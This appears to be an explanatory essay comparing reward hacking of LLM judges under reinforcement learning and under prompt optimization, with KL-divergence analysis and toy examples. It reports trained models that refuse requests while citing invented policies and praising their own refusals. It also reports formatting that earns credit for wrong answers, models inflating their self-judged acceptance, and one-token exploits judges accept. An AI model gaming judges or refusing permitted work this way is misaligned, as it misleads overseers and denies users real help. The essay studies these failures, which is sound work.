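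In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with language-model judges. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. They then used reinforcement learning to train three language models against the smaller judges. When those judges gave a score without reasoning first, every model eventually overoptimized, with the training judge's score approaching 9 while the gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

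With judges that reasoned first, the gold score kept rising too, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one model had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, mark the response as finished and then praise its own refusal. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected. The same model beat the baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

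The gold judge had the same weakness as the judge used in training, so comparing their scores could not reveal the exploit. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, which may have passed on its weaknesses. Optimizing against judges trained without that reasoning led to the usual overoptimization.

Agreement with the gold judge didn't predict these outcomes well either. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the gold judge's scores fell for models trained on the first judge and rose for models trained on the second, in at least one case because the model deceived the gold judge.

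### How far a prompt has moved

KL divergence can also be estimated for a change of prompt. A team can sample replies under the new prompt, compute each reply's log probability under the new and old prompts, and average the differences. This requires access to those probabilities, which providers of hosted models may not offer, and Wahi notes that estimates for long outputs can be noisy.

The number of prompt edits is a poor substitute for the divergence between the old and new replies. Suppose the dishwasher company adds "Give every answer as numbered steps", and the only effect is to eliminate replies without numbered steps. If one reply in five had numbered steps before, the divergence is log 5, or 1.6 nats. If one in 1,000 did, it is 6.9 nats. An instruction to answer English questions in German would produce a huge divergence even if the advice stayed the same.

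For best-of-N, N alone limits the divergence. If no two outputs have the same score, the winner's rank u has the density N·uᴺ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a random output. Among outputs of the same rank, selection makes no difference. The divergence is therefore

∫₀¹ N·uᴺ⁻¹ · log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) du = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u]

The winner's log u averages −1/N, so the result is

log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 64 this is 3.17 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. The true value can be lower when there are ties or a limited set of outputs. For example, if the top-scoring output makes up half of all draws, always selecting it gives a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

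The same calculation applies when the 64 candidates are prompts, if the optimizer model writes them independently and without seeing any scores. Over repeated searches, the distribution of winning prompts can differ from the distribution of proposals by at most 3.17 nats. The same limit applies to the replies the prompts produce, because running the pipeline can't increase the divergence.

But this calculation leaves out the starting prompt, and the company wants to know how far the winner has moved from it. Suppose one reply in 25 cites a section number under the starting prompt, while every proposed prompt includes an instruction to cite one. If every reply then does so, the replies have already moved by at least log 25, or 3.2 nats, before the judge scores anything. Wahi makes a similar point about combining an optimized prompt with best-of-N. The best-of-N bound limits only the effect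 of selection under the new prompt, and adding it to the prompt's own divergence doesn't give a valid bound for the whole change.

The limit also fails when new proposals build on earlier winners. Suppose each proposal changes the amount of detail requested in a prompt by a random amount drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the judge always gives higher scores for more detail. The best of 64 independent proposals averages 2.3 units above the starting prompt. If the optimizer instead runs eight rounds of eight proposals, starting each round from the last winner, it gains an average of 1.42 units per round and ends 11.4 units higher. That is roughly 65 nats from the original pool, though both methods use 64 evaluations.

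OPRO, ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA use earlier results to write new prompts, so the best-of-N limit doesn't apply to them. MIPROv2 is closer to selection, because it doesn't revise its instructions during the search. If its pool contains m equally likely combinations of instructions and examples, the KL divergence of the result from that pool is at most log m nats, however the search chooses. But this doesn't limit how far the chosen prompt can be from the starting prompt.

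Best-of-N and reinforcement learning look more alike when plotted by proxy score, so the dishwasher company could save the prompt from each round and plot technicians' marks against the judge's score instead of estimating KL divergence. The plot would show whether quality continues to rise with the score.

### Five outputs and two flawed scores

A small divergence can still be unsafe. Wahi shows this with the same five-output model used to show how best-of-N can lower quality. Score A overrates the rare outputs d and e, while score B greatly overrates a, the most common output. The last row shows a feature that a stand-in for prompt optimization can make more or less common.

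| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Score A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Score B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Feature f | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Wahi compares three ways of raising the score. Flexible optimization, a stand-in for training, multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ · score) and rescales them to add up to 1. The strength λ increases from 0 to 20. Selection is best-of-N, with N up to 4,096. Limited conditioning, the stand-in for prompts, has one parameter, t, between −2 and 2. It multiplies each probability by e^(tf), rescales, and uses the value of t that gives the highest average score.

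Under score A, the best setting is t = 2, which lowers the probability of output a from 50% to 3% and raises c to 47%, d to 28% and e to 11%. The average score is 0.792, and the average true reward rises from 0.309 to 0.603. Under score B, the best setting is t = −2, which raises the probability of the worthless output a to 92%. The average score is 0.870, but the average true reward falls to 0.042.

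The table gives the average true reward for all three methods. Wahi reports most of these values, and the rest follow from the inputs above.

| Method | Highest under score A | Final under score A | Final under score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible optimization | 0.666 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Selection | 0.680 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Limited conditioning | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.042 |

Limited conditioning avoided most of the damage under score A because t was capped at 2. True reward had already begun to fall slightly by then, and at t = 4 it would have been 0.40, about the same as with flexible optimization. The cap gave little protection under score B because the exploit was already the model's most common output, and limited conditioning ended with a lower true reward than flexible optimization.

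Limited conditioning produced a divergence of 1.22 nats under score A and nearly doubled the true reward. Under score B, the divergence was only 0.44 nats, yet conditioning eliminated most of the true reward. Restricting a prompt optimizer can keep it from finding a rare exploit, but may not help when a judge overrates headings or length, since ordinary replies already have these features.

Limiting the divergence does provide one guarantee. If the judge's error on any output always lies within a range of width W, Wahi shows that a movement of K nats can change its average error by at most

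W · √(K/2)

Under score B the errors run from −0.05 to 0.90, so W is 0.95. By the formula, the average error can grow by at most 0.44, and it grew by 0.39. Beyond 2 nats, the formula's limit is larger than W, the largest change possible, so the formula is no longer informative. For best-of-N, this happens at about N = 20.

Wahi built the example by hand, and real prompts can't be adjusted through a single parameter. The example can refute the claim that limited methods are always safer, but it can't show how often prompts or training exploit real judges.

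### A formatting style that won credit for wrong answers

One well-documented case of training against a real judge began as an accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four language models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B answered questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. After about 400 steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a factual benchmark outside the training data, jumped from about 5% to 95%. No other run showed this jump.

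Su examined the model's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o marked 47 of them (31.3%) correct, but about 40 of those 47 contained neither the reference answer nor its main words. Only 6.7% of all 150 answers contained either. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as the share among answers marked correct, but its table shows about 15%.) Su doesn't explain why this sample's score was so much lower than the 95% in the training curve.

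The answers had gained headings, bullets, bold type and sections labeled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. GPT-4o's verdicts were also stable. When it judged the SimpleQA answers five more times, it marked 32% to 34% of them correct each time.

To test whether the format was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to the answers without changing their content. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when a stronger model did the reformatting. The trained model's score rose by 10 points with the first reformatter and fell by 1.3 points with the second. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because the reformatters may also have corrected some of the facts, and Su doesn't report how many answers contained the reference answer afterwards.

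Soumik's comparison of markdown and plain prose had found GPT-4o nearly neutral, so a team relying on that result might have considered GPT-4o a safe choice. A judge's preference between the two formats may depend on the task or the judge's instructions. Su's run used a long grading template from SimpleQA. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same template as a training reward and warns that less capable judges may accept overly long wrong answers.

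Su later switched to a five-line grading prompt and saw no further cases in many more runs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because only one of the original 16 runs had gone wrong. At that rate, 20 new runs would all look normal about 28% of the time.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

Su's judge gave undeserved credit even though it had the correct answer. Zhou trained Qwen3 4B on its own verdicts, without correct answers to compare against, and it ended up accepting 94% of answers while accuracy stayed near 20%.

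The gap between these two rates cannot exceed 1 − a, where a is the share of answers that are correct, because the judge can wrongly accept only the incorrect answers.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, arithmetic without written reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic without written reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
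| Qwen3 4B, arithmetic with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The largest gaps occurred in the setting without written reasoning, where accuracy was low. A model that already answers most questions correctly can gain less score by misleading its judge.

Several common defenses failed. A larger judge from the same family, with 14 billion parameters, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before the final round of training and 77% after it. Requiring judges from three families to agree reduced the problem, but the panel's rate still rose from 44% to 55%. When Zhou trained the model to produce answers that all three judges would accept, the panel's rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for a 14-billion-parameter judge not used in this training also rose, from 56% to 85%. The model had learned to exploit errors that the judges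 shared, so checking with a new judge did not reveal that the gain was false.

Having the judge solve each problem first also prevented false gains when its verdicts were used as a training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but accuracy still didn't rise. This method also depended on a judge that could solve 93% of the problems, a condition that wasn't met on one of Gozel's programming tasks.

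With Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, three of five runs showed clear inflation. A similar gap appeared without any training when a small Qwen model judged its own programs. As the number of candidates per problem rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the hidden-test pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the hidden-test pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

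### What makes prompt experiments informative about training

The best reason to generalize from prompts to training is that a judge's score does not depend on how an output was produced. If a judge overrates headings in answers from a prompted model, it will overrate the same headings in the same answers from a trained model. In Su's reformatting test, which resembles a small prompt experiment, adding the format to the untrained model's answers more than tripled their score. Running this test before training could have revealed the problem with the judge.

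The ceiling on false gains also applies to both methods, because it depends only on how many outputs are wrong. The dishwasher company's pipeline gave correct advice in 70% of replies, so gaming a pass-or-fail judge could create a gap of at most 30 points between the pass rate and the share of correct replies. The instruction to cite section numbers raised the pass rate to 100%, which produced the full 30-point gap.

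Prompt searches also take little enough computation to repeat. Each of Liu and colleagues' training runs with a reasoning judge used 64 processors for about 120 hours, while GEPA's searches on Qwen3 8B used at most about 7,000 pipeline runs per benchmark. A team could run such a search against several judges, have people examine the results, and repair the judges before training. But the difference is smaller for small models. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about five hours on one processor.

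Wahi's report of the vocabulary preamble and Su's report of headings fit this argument, since both describe a judge that rewarded presentation. But the tasks and judges differed, so the reports don't show that the same exploit appears in both prompt optimization and training. Biddulph and Carroll optimized prompts and trained models on the same flawed rewards, but they chose the flaws in advance.

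### Where the comparison breaks down

Training can strengthen only behavior that a model already sometimes produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the untrained model produced one of 14 known exploits, such as a lone opening brace, in 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, a training step with 256 responses would contain an average of 0.03 rewarded exploits, even if the judge accepted every one. The model didn't learn any of them in 300 steps. To study exploitation, the researchers first had to fine-tune the model to produce the exploits more often.

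A prompt can remove that obstacle in one edit. One judge in the study accepted the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 61% of problems. If an instruction made the model give only that answer, the judge would reward about 156 responses in a step of 256. A prompt search can therefore find an exploit that training would rarely encounter, provided the optimizer model proposes such an instruction.

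Which judge biases prompt optimization finds depends on what the optimizer model already knows. The optimizer may propose headings and extra detail by default, but it is much less likely to suggest answering with a single brace, which Qwen3.6-35B accepted on 85% of problems. Training can strengthen a strange pattern that the model happens to produce, without anyone having to describe it. Prompt experiments may therefore overrepresent familiar biases and miss unfamiliar ones.

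Training and prompt optimization also weight exploits differently. In the training runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, exploitation took hold only on hard questions. The training algorithm compared each response with others to the same question, so an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard questions, where most honest attempts failed, as on easy ones. A typical prompt optimizer averages scores over all the questions, so it does not add this weight. With the same judge, an exploit could therefore appear early in one process but not in the other.

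Gao and colleagues fitted curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but there is also no such curve for prompt optimization. Wahi, Elganayni and colleagues, and Singhal and colleagues mainly compared prompts before and after optimization. They didn't repeatedly measure quality independently during the search, so their results can't show where quality would peak or how fast it would fall. Applying α and β from Gao and colleagues' curves to prompts would be unjustified, because these constants differ between best-of-N and reinforcement learning even when both use the same proxy.

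A team that finds a false gain from a prompt can therefore conclude that its judge has an error, and that the judge would also reward a trained model for the same outputs. The team can expect held-out questions scored by that judge to miss the problem in both prompt optimization and training, and it can test a fix on the outputs that exposed the error. It can't infer how soon training would find the exploit, whether training would find another exploit first, or how much quality would fall. The judge may also be unsafe to train against even if a prompt search finds no exploits.

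Exploits can also pass from prompt optimization into training. Wahi describes pipelines in which an optimized prompt produces several candidates, a judge selects one, and the selected outputs later become training data. Suppose a new instruction raises the frequency of an exploit from one reply in 1,000 to one in ten. If the judge always prefers the exploit and picks from eight replies, the exploit's share of the selected outputs rises from 0.8% to 57%. A model trained on those outputs could learn the exploit and keep using it even after the instruction is gone from the prompt.
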